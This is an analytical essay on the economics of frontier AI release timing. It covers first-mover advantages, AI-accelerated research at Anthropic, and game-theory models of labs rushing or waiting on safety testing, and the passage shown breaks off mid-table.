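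A lead also impresses investors and recruits, though the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Karpf mentions that competitors offer top engineers eight- and nine-figure pay, which suggests that money matters to recruits at least as much as the ranking. For investors, when a lead occurs may matter more than how long it lasts. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released Fable 5.2, and a company in that position may value eight days at the top more than it otherwise would. It would also be unusually reluctant to delay a release.

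Money for computing power is the gain most likely to last, because a company can spend its revenue on chips and use them to build its next model. Todd calls this a flywheel. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If those rates hold, Anthropic will have a growing advantage that a rival can't copy by studying its models.

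Anthropic's sales in the second quarter of 2026 came to about $885 million a week. If a new top model brings in a tenth of that, roughly in line with Fable 5's share in July, then delaying it for two weeks of testing costs about $180 million, or less than two days of Anthropic's spending on computing. The cost is much higher if the delay sets back the whole company's growth. Todd puts that growth at tenfold a year, and at that rate a two-week setback lowers revenue by 8 or 9 percent on every later date. For a quarter like the second of 2026, that is about $1 billion, and the loss would recur every quarter and grow. The low figure is more plausible for a single release, since customers go on buying the older models and rivals' customers don't all decide in the same two weeks. A company that delays every model by two weeks shifts its whole schedule only once, so its loss would be closer to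 the high figure but would not be added again with each release.

### The advantages of coming second

The idea that the first company to enter a market will keep it was standard business advice in the 1970s and early 1980s. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the research behind it and grouped the benefits of entering first into three types: a lead in technology, early control of scarce assets, and buyers' reluctance to switch. They also identified four benefits of entering later. Late entrants can benefit from the pioneer's investments, wait until it is clear what works, enter when a new technology disrupts the market, and take advantage of the pioneer's slowness to adapt.

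All four have happened in AI. Developers who train on answers from a leader's model benefit from work the leader paid for, and Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns it blamed on three Chinese companies. DeepSeek, in effect, waited for o1 to show that reasoning models worked. Reasoning models were also a new technology that gave other companies a chance to compete. Arbel and Tokson argue that American companies had been ahead mainly because they had more chips, and that o1 shifted competition to methods, where Chinese researchers could innovate. Google invented the transformer but was slow to adapt, and a small laboratory overtook it.

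Later research was less favorable to first movers. *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a 1993 study in which nearly half of market pioneers failed. Earlier researchers had missed these failures because the failed firms dropped out of the databases and the surviving followers looked like pioneers. A 2003 study found that going first lowered long-run profits on average. In Europe, the firms that pioneered second-generation mobile phone networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

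Mobile networks are probably the closest parallel to frontier AI, where a new generation comes every few months. Lieberman's *First mover advantage* (2010) says that a technological lead is hard to keep in industries where technology advances quickly, because rivals get more chances to leapfrog the pioneer. Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) applies later work on the same question to AI. According to that work, pioneers do best when the technology changes slowly and the market grows slowly, but in AI both are very fast.

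Following has disadvantages too. Lieberman recommends it mostly to large established firms, which already have the sales staff and factories to overtake a pioneer once the market is ready. Smaller companies often have no choice but to go first. Followers in AI have so far earned little. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, though the Chinese models are only months behind. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai released a cheaper model within a week of the launch of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and many people compared the two. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT whom the magazine interviewed, thinks the leaders' protection from competitors is shrinking, but he expects customers to keep using OpenAI, Google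 and Anthropic for their most important work. If he is right, companies benefit from being among the few at the frontier, and it matters much less which of them is first in a given week.

### AI that speeds up its builder's research

A lead could grow, rather than erode as rivals catch up, if the best model is also the most useful for building the next one. Choi and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, call this an intelligence feedback loop, in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on its next model, pulls further ahead, and may come to dominate the market.

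There is now strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data and staff, and is quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and attributes most of it to AI.

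Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is compatible with a twofold gain in progress, because if AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. Even if that 55 percent took no time, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a related argument on LessWrong that faster coding adds little when other work is the bottleneck, though he notes that some colleagues disagree. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data that would stop progress over the next 12 months and didn't find significant ones, but it changed its mind several times as it got more detail.

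Even so, a faster pace doesn't necessarily make a lead longer. If each developer's speed depends only on how good its own best model is, a rival seven weeks behind will reach every level seven weeks after the leader, however fast they both go. The faster pace does widen the gap in ability. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-week lead is 1.9 points, and at twice that pace it is 3.8. If research gets harder as models improve and the pace drops, that gap shrinks again.

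The lead, measured in time, grows only if the leader has something the rival lacks at the same stage, such as more chips or secret methods. If Anthropic doubled its speed while its closest rival stayed at the old speed, it would gain six months on that rival in six months. METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic is gaining on its rivals. OpenAI responded to Fable 5.2 in eight days, which suggests the lead isn't growing, at least among released models.

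Anthropic evidently thinks its methods are worth protecting. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also argued on safety grounds that faster rivals would make the risks worse. Either way, the worry makes sense only if Anthropic knows something that others don't and could learn quickly.

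This kind of lead does not depend on releasing a model. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were internal and unreleased, according to The Indian Express. For a company that expects its lasting advantage to come from faster research, two weeks of testing before release cost only the premium and whatever the extra sales would have paid for. Delaying internal deployment would slow that research, so the company has a reason to rush any safety check that comes before its own staff get the model.

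### The argument that there is no finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think it is wrong to describe AI competition as a race. Unlike the race to the Moon, it has no end after which the winner keeps the prize, so a country or company that gets ahead has to keep competing. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of the argument applies to companies. They argue that a lead in military AI could become permanent only if its holder used it to conquer or disable the other side, which nobody proposing to "win" has openly defended.

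They argue that knowledge also leaks, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Economic gains are smaller still. Social networks have lasted for years because each person finds them more useful as more people join, but AI products have few of these network effects. Customers care about price, speed and reliability as well as intelligence, so several companies can each be ahead on something. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having, but they think it is worth about as much as a lead in any other competitive industry and doesn't justify abandoning ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

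They doubt that self-improving AI would give the leader a lasting advantage. That would require growth that keeps compounding, but they expect diminishing returns because each extra unit of computing power improves models less than the last. They also expect factories and electricity to become the limit, and China may be better placed on both. Competitors would then catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

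Arbel and Tokson published this argument in May 2026, and METR's findings in November weaken its first step. METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with no strong diminishing returns so far. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement, where AI builds its successor without human help, less than a year away. If that happened, and a few weeks' head start let the leader do something a follower could never undo, it would be possible to win the race permanently. Arbel and Tokson reply that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, so building it first would be a disaster for the winner too.

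Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that knowledge doesn't always leak. A few countries and companies have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because these technologies depend on enormous investment and on skills that engineers learn by doing. Frontier AI is becoming more like this as it gets more expensive. That supports their advice to governments to seek a lasting lead through chips, data centres and power stations. It also means that a seven-week lead in models matters in the long run mostly through the money it brings in to pay for that infrastructure.

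## When does competition push release too early?

A release is too early for developers if they would have earned more in total by all waiting. A release that doesn't reduce their earnings can still be too early for society, whose interests also include users' gains and the damage that developers don't pay for. A company with no competitors can release too early for society because it ignores harm to other people, but only competition makes companies release so early that they reduce their own total earnings. Developers have a reason to welcome a rule that slows everyone down if rushing loses them money, but not if they profit from it at the public's expense.

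### The fear of being second

Competition can bring a launch forward, as economists showed long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that can each adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt earns more until the other follows.

The same logic applies to two developers who are both polishing a model. Suppose the first to release earns 2 for every week it has waited, up to a maximum of 20 in week ten, and the second earns 12. A developer with no rival would release in week ten. But if one plans to do that, the other can release in week nine and earn 18 instead of 12. The one that planned to wait would then do better to release in week eight and earn 16, and so on. The incentive to release earlier disappears at week six, when the first to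 release earns 12, the same as the second, so competition has eliminated the entire gain from being first.

Steg's *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2016) confirms this result for firms that can act only at fixed intervals, provided the intervals are short enough. It also describes Fudenberg and Tirole's exception, in which both firms would earn more by adopting together at a late date than either could earn by going first. If our two developers could each earn 22 by releasing together in week fourteen, neither would gain by releasing first to earn 20. Waiting is then an equilibrium, though rushing remains one.

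The developer that is seven weeks ahead has no such fear as long as it is sure of its lead. But developers are rarely sure, because they can't see each other's unreleased models.

Fudenberg and Tirole's firms harm nobody. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper, adapted their game to AI models that become both better and safer with more work. The first release comes when

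first firm's market share × model's value now = second firm's market share × model's value at the best date

If the first firm to release gets 60 percent of the market, it releases once its model reaches two thirds of its potential value. If it gets 75 percent, it releases at one third. Qi has both firms release on that date, but by his formula the second would do better to wait, so that date makes more sense as the date of the first release.

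Qi divides society's loss into two parts. The first arises because even a monopolist would ignore the harm to the public, and the second because competition leads to an earlier release than a monopolist would choose. Ending the race would remove only the second part.

### Two firms that don't know whether their products are safe

In Qi's model, everyone knows how safe a product is, but in the model of Choi and colleagues, the two firms have to find out. Releasing in the early period shows everyone whether a product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is unsafe. Testing may miss an unsafe product but never identifies a safe one as unsafe. A firm that tests can still release in the late period, but if both products turn out to be safe, the firm that released first keeps the larger share of the market.

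They also assume that early release loses money on average during the early period. Without this assumption, even firms deciding jointly would have no reason to wait.

In a simplified version with perfect tests, each product is safe with probability 0.8. A safe product earns 1 in the early period and an unsafe one costs its maker 9 in damages, so the average result of early release is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. In the late period, two safe products earn 5 each if the firms released at the same time. If one firm released earlier, it earns 5 + s and the other earns 5 − s, where s measures the first-mover advantage.

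Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, meaning that the products are either both safe or both unsafe. If both firms wait, each earns 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average. If s is 3, one firm's average earnings are:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 4 | 1.6 |
| Firm rushes | 5.4 | 3 |

Each firm earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 4 each if neither had rushed. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Going first costs 1 and brings in 0.8s, so rushing is profitable when s exceeds 1.25, which means that the first firm keeps more than 62.5 percent of the later market.

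If the risks are independent, both products are safe with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the first firm benefits from rushing only when 0.64s is more than 1. It must then keep about 66 percent of the market. Being first helps a firm only if its rival's product is also safe, because if the rival's product fails, the firm has the whole market whether it rushed or waited. A race is therefore more likely when the firms use similar technologies.

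There is good evidence that AI models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, versus a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors, even when their developers and designs differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

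But these are wrong answers to test questions, and a release can also be unsafe for other reasons, such as weak filters, which differ between companies. Correlation also matters little when products are probably safe. In the example, going from independent to identical risks lowers the market share needed for a race by only about 3 points. The change would be much larger if each product had only a 50 percent chance of being safe and going early still cost 1, because the necessary s would fall from 4 to 2.

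### Rushing because the rival might

So far each firm has lost 1 by releasing early, whether or not its rival did too. Choi and colleagues assume instead that two firms releasing early split the market, so each earns half as much and pays half the damages. The loss is then 1 for a firm that rushes alone but only 0.5 each if both rush. With s = 1 and perfectly correlated risks, this changes the table:

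| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 4 | 3.2 |
| Firm rushes | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Now a firm should wait if it expects its rival to wait and rush if it expects its rival to rush. This creates two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush, and both firms prefer the first. Choi and colleagues call the second a race driven by fear of missing out. With perfect tests, this race can happen when the gain from going first is between half the early loss and the full loss. In the example, the gain is in that range when the first firm keeps between 56 and 62.5 percent of the later market.

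This case could matter a lot in practice because it requires a smaller first-mover advantage than an ordinary race, and because firms might be able to avoid releasing too early by talking to each other. If a leader convinced its rival that it would spend two more weeks on testing, the rival would want to test too. In the earlier table, with s = 3, the rival would instead see the same promise as a chance to get ahead.

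The case arises only if firms share the early loss when both rush. They probably do for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, since each firm has half the users. They may not for a scandal that would damage a company's reputation however many customers it had. If each firm bears the whole loss of 1 even when both rush, there is no range in which the fear of missing out changes a firm's decision.

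### Waiting for the rival to find out

Competition can also delay release. If two firms' products are very similar, one firm's release shows the second firm whether its own product is safe. The second firm can then free-ride, letting its rival take the risk and entering only if nothing goes wrong.

Choi and colleagues' formulas give a clear example when the risks are perfectly correlated and high. Suppose the products have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, and each firm's tests catch an unsafe product about 71 percent of the time. A safe product earns 100 per period from the whole market, an unsafe one costs 100 in damages, and a firm that releases first keeps 55 percent. One firm's average earnings are then:

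| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 5 | 18 |
| Firm releases early | 2 | 10 |

A firm that releases alone loses 20 on average in the early period and earns 22 later, for a net gain of 2, while its rival watches the outcome without taking any risk and earns 18. Each firm therefore waits and earns 5. If both released early, each would earn 10, because release would show whether the products were safe, whereas the firms' own tests sometimes miss a fault. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, the opposite of a race to the bottom.

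Firms free-ride on a rival's release only when the products are similar and their own tests are weak. If a firm learns more from its own tests than from its rival's experience, it has little to gain from watching the rival. AI developers free-ride in a small way when they approve a new model by comparing it with a rival's model already on sale, which gives them some reason to let others go first.

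Firms can also wait too long when their risks are independent. If most products are unsafe, a rival that releases early will probably fail and leave the market, and the firm that waited may then have the market to itself. Choi and colleagues find that this matters most when going first brings little advantage.

### How the outcome changes with risk

Choi and colleagues calculated which of these failures is possible at different levels of risk. They assumed that the two periods matter equally and that an unsafe product costs as much as a safe one earns in a period. Under those assumptions, early release pays for itself unless the product is more likely than not to be unsafe, so they considered only risks above 50 percent. As the risk rises from there, a race to the bottom gives way to insufficient entry, and eventually competition stops making any difference:

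| Chance that a product is unsafe | Market share the first firm must keep for a race to be possible |
|---|---|
| 55% | more than 61% |
| 60% | more than 75% |
| 65% | more than 93% |
| 67% to 73% | no share is enough, but firms may wait too long |
| above 73% | none; nobody releases early, and the firms' joint profit is highest that way |

Higher risk increases the expected loss from early release. It also lowers the chance that both products survive, and the first-mover advantage matters only if they do. The rival's experience becomes more valuable as well, so firms start to wait for each other. At very high risk, even two firms acting together would not release early.

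These figures show when a failure is possible. Whether it happens also depends on the quality of the tests and how similar the products are. The figures rest on the assumption that when there are two equilibria, firms choose the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can start a race at some risk levels where the table shows none.

The percentages don't apply directly to AI, because no developer would release a model that it thought had a 55 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If damages were nine times the early profit, as in the first example, early release would lose money once the risk passed 10 percent. Choi and colleagues didn't calculate the order of outcomes for that case.

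When the risk is low enough for early release to be profitable in itself (below 50 percent under the paper's assumptions), both firms release immediately, and a firm with no competitor would do the same. Many real releases may fit this case, because a new AI model starts earning money in its first week, and a developer that expects to pay for little of the harm has almost no loss to weigh against that revenue. Such a release could still be far too early for society, but in the paper's model competition would not be the reason.

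### What is best for society

Choi and colleagues find that society is never better off when exactly one firm releases early than when both do, because a second release provides more information. The choice is therefore between both releasing early and both waiting. If a catastrophe would be bad enough and the two periods matter about equally, both should wait, and a race that is bad for the firms is also bad for society.

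In the free-riding example, if both firms release early, the public suffers the damage whenever the products are unsafe, which is 60 percent of the time. If both wait and test, it suffers only when at least one firm misses the fault, which happens 30 percent of the time. Waiting halves the expected damage but gives up one period of benefits. If users gain as much from a safe product as the firms earn, waiting is better for society once a catastrophe costs more than about 267, compared with the 100 that the firms pay. At that level of damage, the firms wait longer than is best for their own profits, but waiting is right for everyone else.

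The result can reverse if the late period matters much more than the early one (more than twice as much, in the example). Early release exposes a fault while the harm is still small, whereas a fault that slips through longer testing causes harm later, when more people depend on the product. Sam Altman has defended early release on similar grounds. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes him as saying that the only appropriate way to address the risks is "to ship product and learn". That argument is strongest when early harms are small and the developer can withdraw the product, and weak when one early failure could be catastrophic.

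Choi and colleagues propose a remedy in two steps. The first is to make firms pay for only part of the damage they cause, with the share set so that what is most profitable for the firms jointly is also best for society. Suppose a safe product earns its maker 1 and gives users a further 3, while an unsafe one causes damage of 40. The maker receives a quarter of the benefits, so it should pay a quarter of the damage, or 10. If it pays less, it will release too early, and if it pays more, it will release too late.

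Liability set this way doesn't stop a race, because each firm would still gain by going first. The second step is to reduce the first-mover advantage and make the firms' technologies less alike. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leader's product, and more computing power and data for academic researchers. They doubt that governments can do enough of this, especially when fear of missing out drives the race, and think regulators may have to restrict risky releases directly.

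A serious weakness of the first step is that developers may disagree with regulators about the risk. In the first example, a regulator that puts the risk at 20 percent would expect damages of 9 to make early release unprofitable. A developer that puts it at 5 percent would expect to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 and would release anyway. Damages would have to exceed 19 to stop it, which would be far too harsh on a developer that agreed with the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes on harm generally fail for this reason when regulators can't observe what developers believe. They propose that a regulator decide directly whether a product needs a limited trial, and then whether to allow general release. A real catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth, so the company couldn't pay the full damages.

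### More than two firms

At least three companies have led the frontier since 2024. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that their main result, that competition leaves the first and second firms equally well off, doesn't generally hold with more than two firms. Qi finds that each additional firm makes the race worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

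Extra firms also make it harder to escape a race driven by fear of missing out, because each firm has to trust all its rivals to wait. But a firm that wants to free-ride has more rivals who might test the market for it. More competition therefore probably makes rushing more common where firms already want to go first, and could make waiting more common where they don't.

Choi and colleagues also assumed at first that competing firms divide the market without cutting prices. When they let competition reduce profits slightly, an ordinary race became possible in more of the situations they examined. This happened because lower profits reduced the firms' joint gain from early release by more than they reduced each firm's gain from releasing first.

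### Releases that a developer can't undo

Early release is useful in Choi and colleagues' model partly because a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. If it can't, knowing that the product is unsafe doesn't help. Without withdrawal, the firms in the free-riding example would pay damages again in the late period, and releasing early together would lose them 20 each instead of earning them 10 each. Two firms that expected to pay all of these damages would both wait.

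Irreversibility matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies. But harm caused by people who download a model can be hard to trace back, so the developer may not bear the consequences. A developer that doesn't expect to bear them will not be deterred by being unable to withdraw the model. Irreversibility therefore makes early release worse for society without necessarily making it less attractive to the developer.

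Developers also choose how to release a model, as well as when. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) compares four options: keeping the model behind a controlled service, giving it to selected defenders before the public, publishing its weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost no restrictions. A developer can withdraw access while the model is behind a controlled service or in the defenders' preview, but not after publishing the weights.

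A limited release lets a developer learn from real use while exposing fewer people to harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the chance of learning something useful rises quickly with the first few users and more slowly after that. In one version of their formula, a trial with a quarter of the users needed to guarantee an answer has a 50 percent chance of providing one. They write that when they first presented the paper, many people thought it implausible that firms would limit a release to learn about risks to society. Anthropic did so in April 2026 by limiting access to its Mythos model to selected users under Project Glasswing.

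A limited release could also make a race less likely, since a developer could win some early customers without exposing everyone to the risk. *The Oracle's Gambit* finds that in computer security, the safety benefit of a limited release depends on how much the new model improves on the previous one, not on its overall capability. Defenders are best protected when attackers are left with a much weaker model. A developer that has just made a large jump in capability therefore has the strongest safety reason to hold back general release, although it probably also has the most to gain from selling the model.

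### Harm that doesn't end when the product is withdrawn

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm whose product fails pays for the damage and leaves the market, while its rival can carry on. But a bad enough disaster might end the business for every firm, for example because governments shut the industry down.

To see what that would change, go back to the first example, with s = 3, perfectly correlated risks and a full early loss of 1 for any firm that rushes. Now suppose that each firm also has an existing business worth 10, and that a disaster caused by either firm would destroy both. One firm's average earnings become:

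| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 14 | 9.6 |
| Firm rushes | 13.4 | 11 |

Previously, a firm did better to rush whatever its rival did. Now it does better to wait if its rival waits, because going first would put its existing business at risk. If the rival rushes, that business is at risk anyway, so the firm might as well rush too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where two firms choose how fast to develop AI and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. In the kind of equilibrium the paper studies, the firms race when the risk is low, show restraint when it is high, and could do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until deployment.

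How much a firm has to lose also matters. In the example, waiting is an equilibrium only if each firm's existing business is worth more than 7. A new company with an excellent model and few customers would still rush, and an established rival that expected this would rush too.

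## Does being ahead make a developer more careful or less?

A developer's position in the race may affect how careful it is, as may how much it has to lose. Most people would expect a comfortable lead to make a developer more careful, since it can spend time on safety and still finish first, and the best-known model of an AI race supports this. In a newer model, only the leader has a reason to slow down, but a longer lead can make it less willing to. In experiments, people respond more to what their rival has just done than to whether they are ahead.

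### A lead as room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

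A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

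s = Δ/e

or complete safety if its lead is bigger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The second team could win with safety of 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it, but letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2. If the lead doubled to 0.6, the leader could afford complete safety.

This makes the intuition exact. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it, and hostility matters because a hostile rival is easier to tempt.

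Armstrong and colleagues describe a race with a single prize, in which each team chooses its level of safety once. But in the market for AI models, a developer that comes second by seven weeks still sells its model. Because losing isn't so bad, this is roughly like low hostility between teams in their race model, which would make the leader safer.

### What teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in ability are large too, and a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety. For µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

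| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, hostility 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, hostility 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, hostility 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster rises with hostility between teams and with the number of teams. They were surprised to find that it also rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows neither chooses a level of safety that suits a typical race. A leader that knows a rival is right behind it cuts its safety almost to zero, while a leader that knows it is far ahead chooses complete safety, and any lead beyond what that requires doesn't reduce the risk further.

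There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If ability matters a lot (µ = 5) and hostility is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. If ability matters little and hostility is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. AI developers fall between the last two columns of the table, because they can test each other's released models but not their unreleased ones.

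*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the industry splits into more firms, they shift resources towards speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to be disastrous.

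They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it makes the result safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

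### Rivals that give up and rivals that leapfrog

A leader could relax completely if its rival gave up. Economists studied this in patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets all or most of the reward, so a firm with no hope of catching up has no reason to keep spending. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can drive a rival out if the rival cannot leapfrog, meaning become the firm with the shorter expected time to discovery. If the rival can leapfrog, both firms keep racing hard.

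Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes. Their models leave out safety, but they imply that the pressure on both firms is greatest in a close race and eases as the lead grows.

Real competitors don't always behave as models predict. Doraszelski (2003) describes the race to sequence the human genome, in which the Human Genome Project was ahead when the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster. Celera didn't give up, and it beat the project to a draft of the genome in 2000. Doraszelski points out that the existing models couldn't explain this, because in them either the follower gives way or accumulated knowledge doesn't affect either side's strategy.

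Laboratory races give the models mixed support. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), which tested the 1987 paper of the same name, found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Followers also didn't drop out as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) did find that tied players made the greatest effort.

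A leader in AI has even less reason to expect its rivals to give up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep overtaking each other, and a company in second place still earns billions of dollars, whereas the loser of a patent race may get nothing. Even Chinese developers have kept competing while several months behind.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

If the rival won't stop, the leader has to decide whether to slow down anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, so a leader can slow down and see what its rival does next. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress.

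Meanwhile, knowledge of how to make AI safe also improves. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. The firms can't affect the threshold, unlike in Gan's model, where they use computing power to improve safety. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a hazard that grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing gives safety time to catch up, but it doesn't remove the hazard at once because the dangerous capability already exists.

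A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is the hazard, which depends only on the more capable firm. The follower can therefore race without adding danger until it catches up, and it earns more by doing so.

Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium with restraint, which they call pacing. The follower always races. The leader races to a distance of its choosing above the threshold, sometimes zero, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both advance at speed g, which involves no risk. If safety is too far behind, the leader doesn't pause, because pausing would mean losing a lot of growth and being exposed to the hazard for a long time.

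The leader's choice to go further before pausing follows from the assumptions, though it can look reckless. A pause shrinks the lead because the rival keeps racing. A seven-week lead would be gone after a seven-week pause, but it would last fourteen weeks if the leader advanced at half speed.

### Slowing down together and slowing down alone

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. If both firms advance at speed g instead of 1, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit at the full rate β.

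Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as little as it is under the real, changing hazard. In one of their examples α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so slowing down together costs 0.5 and slowing down alone costs 1:

| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The firms race, and they can't keep pacing together |
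| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either both race or both pace |
| Above 1 | They can pace, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Even a low constant hazard of 0.3 would make a disaster almost certain if the firms raced for long enough, but they race anyway because they value early profits so highly. If they discount the future heavily enough, no promise or threat between them can stop the race. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that firms lose in a disaster. A firm that also cared about the public's losses would be more willing to pace.

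In the middle range, as in a race driven by fear of missing out, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms level at the threshold would each get a payoff, relative to current profit, of 0.40 if both paced forever and 0.345 if both raced forever. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead can't get the better outcome by slowing down alone. If its rival would race regardless, the leader would get 0.3396 by pacing until the rival drew level and then racing again, and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so racing is better, though only by 1.5 percent.

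Pacing is easier to sustain when the hazard is higher or firms care more about the future. Faster progress on safety also helps, because firms give up less growth by pacing, but it isn't always enough by itself. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can race.

### Why a longer lead can mean less restraint

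Take the same numbers, a constant hazard of 0.9, and a rival that will pace once it has drawn level. The leader starts at the safety threshold. Its lead is the time its rival would need to reach that point at full speed. The model's formulas give the leader these payoffs:

| Lead | Slow down now | Keep racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
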